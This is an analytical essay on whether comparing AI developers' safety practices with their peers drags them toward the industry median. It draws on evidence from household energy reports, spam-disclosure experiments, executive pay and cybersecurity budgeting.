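# Does benchmarking against peers push AI safety practice toward the industry median?

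## What it means to measure safety against peers

Benchmarking against peers means judging an organisation's performance by comparing it with similar organisations. Companies do this with costs, salaries and delivery times, and many do it with safety. A security manager who wants to know whether the budget is big enough will often start by finding out what firms of the same size spend. This gives a quick answer, but its value depends on how safe the other firms are, because a company can match its industry and still be unsafe if the whole industry is.

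Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have no agreed measure of acceptable risk, so the easiest way to judge their own safety practices is to compare them with a rival's. Over time, the practices of companies that do this could settle in the middle of the industry's range, fall toward the weakest or rise toward the best. Wherever they settle may or may not be safe enough.

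### An industry without a number

Some older industries have numerical safety targets, so an engineer can check a design against them without knowing anything about competitors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

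A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards, such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A capability threshold defines when a developer must act but not how much risk may remain afterwards, because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, it uses ability as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm.

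*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" in the frameworks with no measurable conditions attached. It is also unclear whether a common numerical risk threshold will emerge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that acceptable risk thresholds may vary across regions, and that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice remains limited.

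Nobody can put a confident figure on the total risk from a model, because catastrophes are rare, they depend heavily on context, and there is little data on them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, observe that people can still compare two models meaningfully when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. This makes it appealing to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own last model, or a competitor's model. Several developers have chosen competitors, and their frameworks contain clauses that let them relax safeguards when a rival's are weaker. Williams and colleagues find this odd by the standards of other industries, and find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because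 a competitor had killed more people.

### What goes into a peer benchmark

A peer benchmark is a target or judgement based on what comparable organisations do. An absolute standard is a target based on an acceptable level of risk or harm, regardless of what others do; the aviation figure is an example. Practice is adequate if it meets a stated absolute standard. Whether a firm's practice is adequate therefore can't be determined from peer data alone, because a firm well above its peers can still fall short of the standard and one below them can meet it.

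"We benchmark against our peers" is also a much vaguer statement than it sounds, because it leaves out four decisions.

A peer comparison depends on who counts as a peer. A developer could compare itself with the three best-funded laboratories or with everyone who has ever released a model, and it will look better in the second group. The date of the comparison also matters. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and found developers inconsistent about which they use. The choice matters because a baseline of current models shifts whenever someone releases a riskier one, whereas a baseline fixed in 2023 works much like an absolute standard.

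A gap between a firm and its peers also depends on what is measured. Spending is easy to count, but a firm can spend a lot badly. Public documents are convenient for outsiders to compare, but a firm can improve its documents without changing its practice. The comparison is also rough because developers' thresholds differ in scope, specificity and the categories of risk they address, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

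People care about outcomes, but when disasters are rare, outcomes provide almost no information about how safe firms are. Suppose each of five firms has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, independently of the others. Even at that high risk, the chance that all five avoid one in a given year is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. If each firm's risk were 1%, the chance would be about 95%, so a year without a disaster is only weak evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 5%.

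A firm also has to choose whether to aim for the level of the weakest peer, the median, the mean or the best. Researchers who study how companies set goals do not assume that every company looks at the middle. *Knowing Your Place* argues that managers monitor two peer benchmarks at once, a "top performance threshold" at the highest levels in the group and a lower "reference group threshold".

The last decision is whether firms above the target may come down to it. Under a raise-only rule, firms below the target move up and firms above it stay where they are. Williams and colleagues describe a similar principle in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be "globally at least as good" as the existing state of the art. Like the competitor clauses in AI frameworks, this principle makes a comparison with what others have already built, but it prevents decline, while the competitor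 clauses permit it.

### Five firms

An invented example shows how much the last two decisions matter. Suppose five firms have safety scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80, and a score of 70 is adequate. Only one firm is adequate at the start. The median score is 30 and the mean is 36.

If every firm moves to the median, all five score 30. The two weakest firms improve, but the strongest drops by 50 points, the industry's average falls from 36 to 30, and no firm is adequate any more. Anyone tracking only the differences between firms would see the gaps close and count this as a success.

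If the rule only lets firms raise their scores, the two weakest move up to 30 and the scores become 30, 30, 30, 40 and 80. That is plainly better, but the median is still 30, so no firm has any reason to improve further, and four of the five remain inadequate.

The industry behaves quite differently if firms aim for the mean instead of the median. The first target is 36, and the three weakest firms rise to it. This lifts the mean to 45.6, above the fourth firm's 40, so four firms move up and the mean rises to about 52.5. If the four laggards stand at *m*, the next mean is (4*m* + 80)/5, so each round closes a fifth of their remaining distance to 80. They pass 70 on their eighth move. With one move per annual budget, that takes eight years, which may be a long time to be inadequate. The rise depends entirely on the single firm at 80, an outlier whose high score raises the mean but not the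 median. Two firms that both say they aim for "the industry average" could therefore be on very different paths.

Suppose instead that each firm may fall to one point above the weakest. Four firms can end at 11, with the weakest still at 10. If every firm has to match the best, all of them reach 80.

All of these results lean on the firm at 80. Give it a score of 50 and run the rules again:

| Rule | Result with the top firm at 80 | Adequate firms | Result with the top firm at 50 | Adequate firms |
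|---|---|---|---|---|
| All move to the median | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0 |
| Only firms below the median rise | 30, 30, 30, 40, 80 | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 40, 50 | 0 |
| Only firms below the mean rise, repeatedly | Creep toward 80 | 5 in the end | Creep toward 50 | 0 |
| Each falls to just above the weakest | 10, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 0 | 10, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 0 |
| All match the best | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 5 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 |

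Now no peer rule gets any firm to 70. The weakest score, the median, the mean and the best all lie within the group's range, so when the highest score is inadequate, the target is too. Even "match the best" leaves all five firms 20 points short.

A firm can sometimes surpass all its peers by copying them, because different firms may lead on different components of safety. A single overall score hides these differences. If two firms both score 50, one with excellent monitoring and poor security and the other the reverse, a firm that copied the stronger half of each would outscore them both. The peer ceiling is the score a firm would get by adopting the best practice found at any peer on every criterion. It can be well above the best firm's actual score, but it is still limited by what peers do and may not reach 70.

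### Why firms copy each other

The example takes the rules as given, but real firms often drift into following a rule that nobody wrote down. Researchers who study organisations have two main explanations for this.

DiMaggio and Powell give a sociological explanation in *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983). They argue that once organisations form a recognisable field, rational managers make them increasingly alike even while trying to change them. They attribute this to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over the organisation, such as governments and funders. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to copy one another.

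Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of the cases behind the theory. When WNET, a New York public television station, faced heavy cuts in government funding, it hired consultants. They recommended a more top-down structure, partly to make the station seem modern, and WNET ended up looking like any other broadcaster. Much of the benefit was legitimacy, since an organisation that resembles its peers is easier to defend to people who cannot judge its work directly.

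Powell (2023) summarises the argument in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture on the paper's legacy. Organisations in the same niche grow alike where competition is fierce and selects strongly for performance. Where it does not, they may still grow alike if they belong to a well-structured field and any one of three conditions holds: they share a source of regulation, professionals are shaping the field, or success is ambiguous or unpredictable. AI safety seems to fit the last condition very well, because a developer that has never had a catastrophe cannot easily tell whether it was careful or lucky.

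*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* examined how uncertainty affects copying, using buyers' choices of investment bank as adviser in 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. Buyers copied in three separate ways: they followed common choices, the choices of particular kinds of firm, and choices that had turned out well. Uncertainty strengthened the copying of common choices and some of the copying of particular kinds of firm. It did not strengthen the copying of successful choices, which appeared only when outcomes were highly visible. Hiring a bank is very different from securing an AI model, but if the pattern carries over, we would expect firms in a field with great uncertainty and few visible outcomes to copy what is common rather than what is effective.

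The other explanation starts inside the firm. In 1963 Richard Cyert and James March proposed that managers cannot weigh all the available information, so they simplify by setting an aspiration level, a performance goal that divides success from failure. That goal depends partly on the firm's own history and partly on its peers' performance. Later work, including a 1998 study by Henrich Greve, tested how firms respond to it. *All Aspirations are not Created Equal* (Kim, Finkelstein and Haleblian, 2015) sets out the standard prediction that a firm below its aspiration level searches for alternatives and becomes more willing to make risky changes, while a firm above it searches less and sticks with what it is doing. *Signposts for Problemistic Search* (2025) traces this pattern to satisficing, in which organisations keep looking only until they find something that performs well enough.

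For the five firms, this is the raise-only rule. If the median is the goal, the theory predicts that firms below it will climb and firms above it will stay put, so the five will stall at 30, 30, 30, 40 and 80. The theory gives no reason for the firm at 80 to come down, so a drop would need another cause, such as the cost of safeguards that rivals do without.

*Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* found that business units which beat their previous goal tended to set a higher one next, so when a firm compares itself with its own past, success moves the target. A target based on peers moves only when the peers' performance changes. Peers' results are also harder to learn from. Kim and colleagues note that managers can see other firms' results fairly easily but rarely have the information to work out what produced them. A developer can quickly read a rival's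 published policy and still have very little idea whether the safeguards behind it work.

### The case for looking sideways

There is a strong case for peer comparison, mainly because it takes less work than estimating absolute risk. A full estimate requires threat models, probabilities and data that may not exist, whereas a comparison requires some reading and perhaps a survey. For a small firm, the only alternative to a peer benchmark may be no benchmark.

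Measuring safety against peers also shows what is feasible. If one firm scores 80, the others cannot credibly claim that 80 is technically impossible or would bankrupt any firm that tried to reach it. An absolute standard drawn up on paper comes with no such proof, so firms can dismiss it as unrealistic. But if the best firm scores only 50, the laggards can call 70 unrealistic too, and nobody has a counterexample.

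Comparison also pools knowledge. Each firm has seen different attacks and made different mistakes, so common practice may reflect more experience than any one firm has. If five firms each make an independent and unbiased guess at the right level of protection, the average of their guesses has one-fifth of the variance of a single guess. But if the firms have been copying each other, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only 16%. Averaging does not remove a shared bias, such as one from commercial pressure that pushes all the firms toward doing too little. Comparison is therefore most useful when firms make their own judgments, which benchmarking tends to discourage.

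Public rankings are meant to motivate companies by comparing them. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored AI companies on 42 safety policies and hoped that the results would encourage transparency, expose gaps and start a "race to the top". That hope is reasonable, since few companies want to rank last. But the 42 policies came from *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, and a company's score did not depend on how the others did. If every company had done badly, all of them would have scored low, which a comparison with the median would not show.

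## Electricity users and spam-sending companies shown how they compare

The theory of aspiration levels predicts that a firm ahead of its peers will stay where it is. Researchers have tested something close to this by telling people and companies how they compare with others and then measuring what they do. In the best-known experiment, on household electricity, people who had been using less than average began to use more.

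### Messages on doors in San Marcos

Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, studied 290 households in San Marcos, California. The researchers read each household's meter twice within two weeks to establish a baseline. They then matched households with similar use, split them at random into two groups and left a message on every door, followed by a second a week later.

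Every message gave the household's own daily use, the neighbourhood average and some tips for saving energy, such as using fans instead of air conditioning. One group got only this information. For the other group, the researchers also drew a face by hand, happy if the household had used less than the average and sad if it had used more. Psychologists call a belief about what most people do a descriptive norm, and a belief about what most people approve of an injunctive norm. The face added an injunctive norm to the descriptive one, which most peer benchmarks don't do.

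The table gives the changes from the baseline in kilowatt-hours (kWh) per day. An asterisk marks the statistically significant ones.

| Households | One week after the first message | Three weeks after the second message |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, comparison only | −1.22* | −1.03 |
| Light users, comparison only | +0.89* | +0.98* |
| Heavy users, comparison and sad face | −1.72* | −1.23* |
| Light users, comparison and happy face | +0.24 | +0.10 |

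Heavy users who saw only the comparison cut their use by about 6% in the first week, as the researchers wanted. Light users who saw only the comparison raised theirs by about 9%. Light users who also got a happy face hardly changed their use.

The changes in the two comparison-only groups nearly cancelled out. The 64 heavy users together saved 78 kWh a day and the 79 light users added 70, so average daily use fell by about 0.05 kWh from 15. The gap between heavy and light users shrank by almost a fifth. By the last reading, the light users' increase outweighed the heavy users' saving. As Schultz and colleagues point out, the total depends on how many people start on each side of the average, so a message sent to a population mostly on the better side can make things worse overall.

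The experiment's main weakness is that every household got a message. Without an untreated group, nobody knows how much use would have changed anyway, and some movement toward the average was bound to happen. For example, a family that was on holiday for part of the baseline fortnight would look like a light user, and its use would rise when it came home. This can't easily explain the whole rise among light users who got no happy face, because it should have affected those who got one just as much, and their use barely went up.

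But the evidence that the face made the difference is weaker than the paper's significance markers make it look, because the paper tests each group against its own baseline and not against the other group. Calculations from the reported test statistics show that in the first week, light users without a face increased their use by 0.65 kWh more than those with one, with a standard error of about 0.45, so chance could easily explain the difference. By the last reading the difference was 0.88 kWh, with a standard error of about 0.43, which is harder to attribute to chance. The rise toward the average is probably real, but the evidence comes from only about 160 light users in one town.

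Saving electricity is also very different from AI safety work. Schultz and colleagues note that it saves the household money, happens in private and is widely approved of, whereas safeguards cost a developer money. Light users who drifted up toward the average paid higher bills, but a developer that drifts down to the average keeps the savings. The pull toward the average could well be stronger for the developer, though a company's budgets, committees and published commitments slow its drift. A household can also read its meter, while a developer has no comparable measure of its safety.

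### The same idea at 600,000 households

Two entrepreneurs used the finding to start Opower, a company that launched in 2008 and sold utilities a printed "home energy report" to send to customers. In a retrospective on their experiment, Schultz and colleagues (2018) describe the report's key ingredient as the neighbourhood comparison combined with a message of approval. Each report compared a household with 100 neighbours who had similar floor space and the same type of heating, according to *Opower*, a summary of the trials by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised experiments.

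The trials assigned households at random to receive the reports or not, so they had the untreated group that the San Marcos study lacked. *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (Allcott 2009) measured a saving of 1.9 to 2.0% in an experiment with 80,000 households in Minnesota. The published article of the same name (Allcott 2011) covered nearly 600,000 households at twelve utilities and found an average saving of 2.0%, about what a short-run price rise of 11 to 20% would achieve.

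Light users did not increase their use on average at this scale. The heaviest tenth of households cut theirs by 6.3% and the lightest tenth by 0.3%, so nearly all the improvement came from people with the most room to improve. This closely resembles the raise-only rule. But Opower's reports combined the comparison with approval, so the trials can't show whether the comparison alone would have led light users to use more electricity.

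These results also leave unclear whether the approval kept light users from increasing their use. Allcott compared households just either side of the cut-offs between the reports' approval categories and found that the category made no significant difference. If a smiling face restrained light users, one might have expected some sign of it there, though the test covers only households near a cut-off.

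An average can also hide increases in electricity use by some households. Schultz and colleagues describe a reanalysis by Costa and Kahn (2013), which found that some politically conservative households used more electricity after getting the reports. These were heavy users who neither donated to environmental groups nor paid for renewable energy. Schultz and colleagues suspect that these households saw conservation as a norm of a group they wanted to keep their distance from. A benchmark may have little effect on an AI developer that doesn't regard the other firms as its peers.

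The savings lasted reasonably well. According to J-PAL, households that stopped receiving reports after two years went on using about 0.6 kWh a day less than the control group, and those that kept receiving them saved 50 to 60% more than that. But these are small changes that a family can make by turning off lights. A 2% saving is a good result from a letter, but a developer whose safety score is 30 and needs to be 70 would need a much larger improvement.

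### Companies that send spam

Companies may not behave like households, so Andrew Whinston of the University of Texas and his co-authors used spam to test how companies respond to comparison. Most spam comes from computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, so a company that sends a lot of it probably has weak security and may not know it. Outsiders can estimate the volume without the company's help by setting traps that catch the messages.

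*How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised experiment on 7,919 US organisations. Brooks explains the design in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, an article for the university. The researchers sorted the organisations into groups of three, matched by industry and size. They left one organisation in each group alone. They e-mailed the second a private report with its spam volume, some of the internet addresses responsible and its rank among its peers. They sent the third a similar report and told it that anyone could look up its figures on a public website.

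Over the next six months, companies that received private reports did no better as a group than companies that received none, even though their managers knew how they compared with their peers and which addresses to look at. Among companies with public reports, the worst quarter of spammers cut their spam by a third. Smaller spammers probably did not cut theirs, which Whinston attributed to the amounts being too small to worry about.

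The experiment shows that the worst performers improved, and only under public scrutiny. It is much less informative about the best performers. A company that sends no spam has none to reduce, and no company would choose to be infected because its peers are. If good performers did relax, they would patch late or leave a security post vacant, and that could take more than six months to lead to spam.

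*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) also found no effect from private reports. It assessed 129 organisations from the outside and found 46% of them at high or critical risk. The researchers sent private reports covering 40 of the organisations, with advice on fixing the problems. Eight months later, organisations had fixed about half of the critical and high-severity flaws, at the same rate with or without a report. Each report was a single e-mail about an organisation's own flaws, so the study tests private warnings more than peer comparison. A trade newspaper also published a summary of the study during those eight months, which may have prompted some organisations without a report to act.

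In *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure*, an earlier project by Whinston's group, Tang, Linden and colleagues (2013) followed 1,718 networks in eight countries to see what happens when a website names the worst spam senders. Starting in May 2011, they published monthly lists of the ten organisations sending the most spam in the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey, but withheld the equivalent figures for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Iran. After adjusting for earlier spam and network size, they estimated that publication cut spam by about 16%, with larger cuts at networks that had been sending more.

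I trust the direction of the effect more than its size. The study was not randomised, because the researchers chose countries where they could get publicity, and the result depends heavily on the adjustments, which shrink the estimated effect by about 80%. In the raw figures, spam fell by an average of 55% in the countries with lists and 46% in those without. The Netherlands, which had no list, improved by 71%, while Belgium, its matched partner, improved by 56%.

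Tang and colleagues found that the more spam a country's top sender put out, the less the other networks there improved. The tenth-largest sender's volume made no detectable difference. They conclude that organisations look at the worst behaviour on the list and ignore the mediocre, so a terrible performer at the top makes everyone else feel less pressure. But the estimated effect is tiny. An extra million messages a month from the worst sender was associated with about 200 more from each of the others, compared with an average reduction of nearly 18,000.

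The improvement may not last, either. In *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues (2020) randomised 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions. Half got three e-mails over five months with their spam and phishing figures and their rank among peers. The treatment also included a public web page. Spam fell on one of two measures. The first two e-mails had a clear effect but the third did not, which the researchers take as a sign that firms had stopped paying attention.

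Overall, the e-mails did not reduce the number of phishing sites (fake websites that steal passwords) on the firms' servers, but the reduction among firms outside the hosting business was marginally significant. Web-hosting companies earn money from the customers who run such sites, and the harm falls on strangers. In a fuller version of the study, Zhuang and colleagues found that firms responded more in countries with well-developed information technology, where they had more skill and money to fix problems.

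AI safety resembles the phishing case more than the spam case, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders and the safeguards may inconvenience paying customers. Spam can also be very easy to stop. The security chief of a medical centre told Tang and colleagues that after it came first on their list, staff found one user whose account had sent thousands of messages and asked her to change her password, which stopped the spam immediately. Protecting a model's weights from a well-funded attacker is much harder. Public grades for AI developers can create the kind of publicity that pushed the worst spammers to improve, but they have no equivalent of the spam trap, because outsiders can't count the attacks that would have succeeded.

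### Chief executives' pay

Comparison with peers pushes executive pay up. Bizjak, Lemmon and Naveen (2008) found that boards commonly set a chief executive's pay by reference to a group of peer companies, usually aiming at or above the median. They see this largely as a practical way to find out what it costs to keep a good executive. Faulkender and Yang (2010) are more suspicious because they found that companies tend to pick peers with highly paid chief executives, which makes a raise easier to justify.

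Aiming at the median would not by itself keep pay rising, for the same reason that the five firms stalled at 30. But suppose their scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80 are salaries, and boards raise any salary below a target set 10% above the median. The target goes from 33 to 36.3 to 39.9, and after nine rounds no salary is below 70. In the eleventh round the target passes 80, and even the best-paid executive gets a raise. Pay never stops rising, because the target is always 10% above the median.

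The same rule applied to safety scores would raise all five firms above 70, even if the best started at 50. None of the peer rules in the earlier table could do that. A developer could adopt such a rule, but it has much less reason to than a board setting pay. A chief executive gains directly from a raise, and few boards want to announce that they have hired someone below average. Most of the people who would gain from better safeguards don't work for the developer. The freedom to choose peers can also lower the target, since a developer that wants to spend less can compare itself with weaker firms.

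Even a safety budget that rose this way might not improve safety much. Boards can see exactly what other chief executives earn, and pay can rise every year without the executives getting better at their jobs.

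## Security budgets set by what similar companies spend

Companies compare their cybersecurity budgets much as they compare executive pay. When the head of security, usually called the chief information security officer, asks the board for money, the directors want to know whether the amount is reasonable. Few directors can evaluate the security technology itself, but they can all understand a claim like "we spend 11% of our IT budget on security, and similar companies spend 10.9%". If the figures are close, the board can consider the company "in line with peers" and move on.

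Setting security budgets by what peers spend seems to be very common. Security Magazine, a trade publication, reports that 91% of security chiefs and other senior security and risk managers use peer data. It doesn't name the survey or the sample, so the exact figure deserves little weight, and a manager can look at peer data without setting a budget by it. Directors do care about the comparison, though. In *It Pays to Know How Your Cybersecurity Stacks Up*, an article from Tanium, which sells benchmarking tools, the head of a research firm says boards and management teams "don't want to be doing less than others." A board that thinks this way will worry about a budget below the peer figure, but not particularly about one above it.

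### Where the peer figure comes from

The research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search survey security chiefs every year. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) covers 587 of them. On average, their companies spent 10.9% of the IT budget on security, or 0.69% of revenue.

Security's share of the IT budget can change for reasons that have little to do with risk. It rose from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024, so peer comparison didn't freeze spending. It then fell by a percentage point in 2025, even though the average security budget grew by 4%, because IT spending grew faster. IANS attributes the faster IT growth to AI and cloud computing. A firm with a constant IT budget of $3 million would have matched its peers by spending $357,000 on security in 2024 and $327,000 in 2025. It could have cut $30,000 and still matched them, without any evidence that attackers had become less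 dangerous.

The figure also depends heavily on which companies the survey covers. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*, a 2026 benchmark from RH-ISAC, a group that retail and hospitality companies use to share information about threats, puts security at only 5.8% of the IT budget. A company with a $3 million IT budget that spends $250,000 on security, or about 8.3%, is above that survey's average but well below the other's.

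RH-ISAC's own averages are also hard to reconcile. Security takes 0.75% of revenue and IT takes 3.9%, which would make security about 19% of IT spending, but the reported average is 5.8%. Averages across different firms don't have to be consistent with each other, and some firms may keep part of their security spending outside the IT budget. But a director who sees only one of these ratios could be badly misled.

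A more serious problem is that the companies behind the average may be underprotected. Only 11% of the security chiefs in the 2025 survey told IANS that they had enough staff, and 53% said their teams were understaffed. Security chiefs have an incentive to say this, but if even half of the complaints are fair, a firm that spends the average amount is copying a group in which understaffing is common.

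### Do companies really copy each other's spending?

Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, most of them security chiefs at large organisations, for *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*. IBM sponsored the study and found most of the participants. The executives were asked to pick their top three ways of deciding which threats to tackle first from a list of ten. They most often chose industry best practices and formal frameworks, which are structured lists of what a security programme should contain. "What peers are doing" seems to have ranked last, below "gut".

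That question was about priorities, not the size of the budget, and people may not like to admit that they copy. But when the executives described how they won money, they also mentioned frameworks far more often than they mentioned peers. A security chief would use a framework to show the board where the gaps were and what it would cost to close them. When senior managers pushed back, it was often because they doubted the team could carry out so many projects at once.

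Among the interviewees, 46% thought that their own organisation spent about the right amount on security, but only 7% thought that their peers did, and 64% said that peers spent too little. Some of them probably overrated their own organisations. Still, someone who believes that the rest of the industry underspends has little reason to aim for its average. One security chief told Moore and colleagues that managers had asked for biometric logins because everyone else was getting them. He refused because he thought they would do nothing to stop an attack and would raise the cost of the help desk.

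Larger surveys give mixed evidence of imitation. *Institutional pressures in security management* (Cavusoglu et al., 2015) surveyed IT managers at 241 organisations about how much their competitors were investing in security. Firms whose managers thought competitors were investing heavily tended to have stronger security resources themselves (correlations of around 0.5). But the link almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for other pressures and for the firm's own assessment of its needs. Pressure from regulators, business partners and professional bodies still made a difference.

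This is evidence against simple copying of rivals, though it isn't decisive. Managers who thought their competitors invested heavily usually thought the same of their business partners (correlation 0.70), so the two influences are hard to separate in the survey data. The survey also relied on one manager's impressions at each firm.

Shao, Siponen and Pahnila (2019), in *To Calculate or To Follow Others*, argue that security managers copy their peers, partly because a manager who makes the same mistake as everyone else can share the blame. They surveyed 106 Finnish organisations and found that managers who set aside their own judgement used security standards more. Managers with strong reputations were more inclined to set aside their own judgement, which fits the idea that they had more to lose.

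The evidence for herding is weaker than it seems. The researchers measured it with statements such as "It is not my own preferences that select this information security management standard", but a manager could agree with that because a regulator had chosen the standard. The strongest predictor of using a standard was the manager's confidence in predicting its benefits, which seems more like calculation than imitation. The researchers also measured the use of standards, not budgets.

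*Institutional Isomorphism in Organizational Cybersecurity* (2020) analysed the annual reports of 87 large organisations and their competitors and found that pressure to imitate had a significant effect over time. But annual reports show what companies write about security, so the finding may reflect copied wording rather than copied budgets.

### What happens to firms above the average

There seems to be no published evidence that boards cut security budgets for exceeding the peer figure. A good test would follow individual firms' budgets before and after directors saw the comparison, which none of these studies did. About one in seven security chiefs in the 2025 survey had their budgets cut, but IANS attributes the tighter budgets to the wider economy.

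The closest thing to an example comes from the consultancy BCG, which describes a company that was spending more than its peers on controlling which employees could use which systems. The company was spending more because a large team was doing routine work by hand. Automating that work reduced costs and improved the controls.

Security chiefs also choose when to bring up the comparison. They have good reason to show it to the board if their budget is below average, and can leave it out otherwise. Benchmarking would then push budgets up but not down, at least until a finance director looks up the average.

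A firm's security spending can fall to the industry average as a share of its IT budget without anyone cutting it. Suppose a company spends 13% of its IT budget on security, then freezes the security budget while the IT budget grows by 10% a year. After two years, security's share is 10.7%. The board would still see the company as roughly in line with its peers, and a survey would record its security budget as flat.

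### Working out the right amount without looking at peers

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a model in which a firm's best level of security spending depends on its own vulnerability and on how much it could lose. Without this spending, a breach that would cause a loss of *L* has probability *v*, so the expected loss is *vL*. In one version of the model, spending *z* lowers the probability of a breach to *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how effective the spending is.

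Take *a* = 0.00001. The first $100,000 then halves the probability of a breach, the next $100,000 brings it down to a third of its original level, and each further dollar achieves less than the one before. The firm wants to minimise the total of its spending and its remaining expected loss:

*z* + *vL*/(*az* + 1)

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens at

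*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*

This formula doesn't include other firms' budgets. If the expected loss is below $100,000, the best amount to spend is zero, because even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss.

Suppose two companies each have an IT budget of $3 million. One has an expected loss of $500,000, perhaps because it holds little sensitive data, and the other has an expected loss of $4.5 million. If both follow a peer norm of spending 11% of the IT budget on security, each spends $330,000.

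| | Low-risk firm | High-risk firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no security spending | $500,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Best spending | $124,000 | $571,000 |
| Total cost at the best spending | $347,000 | $1,242,000 |
| Spending under the 11% norm | $330,000 | $330,000 |
| Total cost under the norm | $446,000 | $1,377,000 |

Each firm spends $330,000, which is more than two and a half times what the low-risk firm should spend and little more than half what the high-risk firm should. The mistakes cost the low-risk firm about $99,000 and the high-risk firm about $135,000. Both security chiefs could truthfully tell their boards that they were in line with peers. Comparing averages wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the two best budgets average $347,000, close to what each firm spends.

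An organisation that bases its security budget on its own risks can budget very differently from its peers. BCG describes a large government-owned bank that decided its public role required its systems to keep running even during an attack. The bank was willing to invest $250 million in backup systems, much more than other organisations of its size would spend.

The model is seriously limited as a guide to adequate practice because a company using it will normally count only its own losses. Suppose a breach at the low-risk firm would also harm its customers, adding $4 million to the expected loss. The best spending for everyone concerned would then be $571,000, but the best spending for the firm alone would still be $124,000. In this case, following the peer norm would help somewhat by raising the firm's spending to $330,000. An AI developer could likewise calculate the best spending for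 itself perfectly and still leave the public with far too much risk.

### Why a peer figure can still be useful

To use the Gordon-Loeb model, a firm must estimate the probability of a breach, the likely loss and the effect of its spending. Shao and colleagues think this is so hard in practice that it is more realistic for managers to look at what other companies do. Many security chiefs also dislike presenting such estimates. One told Moore and colleagues that he didn't want to sell security to the board by claiming "there's a 20% chance of a $20 million breach" over five years, because he doubted it would persuade executives.

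But the estimates don't have to be very good to beat the peer norm. In the example, the low-risk firm does better with the model unless its estimate of the expected loss is too high or too low by a factor of more than about 3.7. For the high-risk firm, the factor is about 2.4. Errors of that size are quite possible with so little data on losses, especially as the firm also has to guess how effective its spending will be. So a firm with even a rough idea of its risk should probably base its budget on that, though a firm with no real idea may do as well by copying its peers.

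The best defence of benchmarks is that they help underfunded teams. IANS tells security chiefs to use its figures to argue for more money, and a board that ignores a technical argument may well respond when told that the company spends less than its competitors. Suppose the high-risk firm spends only $200,000, for a total cost of $1.7 million. If the security chief uses the 11% norm to raise the budget to $330,000, the total falls by about $323,000.

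The firm still needs another $241,000, and the peer figure can't help the security chief get it. It may even hurt the request, because the board can now reply that the company spends as much as its peers. Matching peers also offers some legal protection. Cavusoglu and colleagues point out that a firm sued after a breach can argue that it followed best practice and so was not negligent, though courts don't always accept common practice as reasonable care.

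### Does spending more prevent breaches?

All of this assumes that spending more makes a company more secure, and the evidence for that is thin. ThoughtLab's *Cybersecurity Solutions for a Riskier World* surveyed executives at 1,200 large organisations in 16 countries between December 2021 and February 2022. According to Security Magazine's summary, organisations that reported several material breaches in 2021 had spent 12.3% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity, compared with 12.8% for those that reported none. A material breach was one that caused a large loss, exposed many records or seriously disrupted the business.

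The difference is only half a percentage point, but at organisations this large it averaged $4.7 million. As a group, the organisations with several serious breaches spent 12.3%, well above the 2021 average of 9.9% in the annual IANS survey. The two surveys covered different companies and may have counted costs differently. Still, a security chief at one of those organisations could have told the board that the company was spending more than its peers.

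The survey shows only a correlation, which could understate or overstate the benefit of spending. Gandal, Moore and colleagues note in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* that firms often invest after a breach, which makes heavy spending and attacks appear together. If that happened here, the true benefit could be larger than half a point. It could also be smaller, because a well-run company may spend more and have fewer breaches for other reasons, such as careful staff. Respondents also reported their own breaches, and a company with poor monitoring may have reported none because it failed to notice them.

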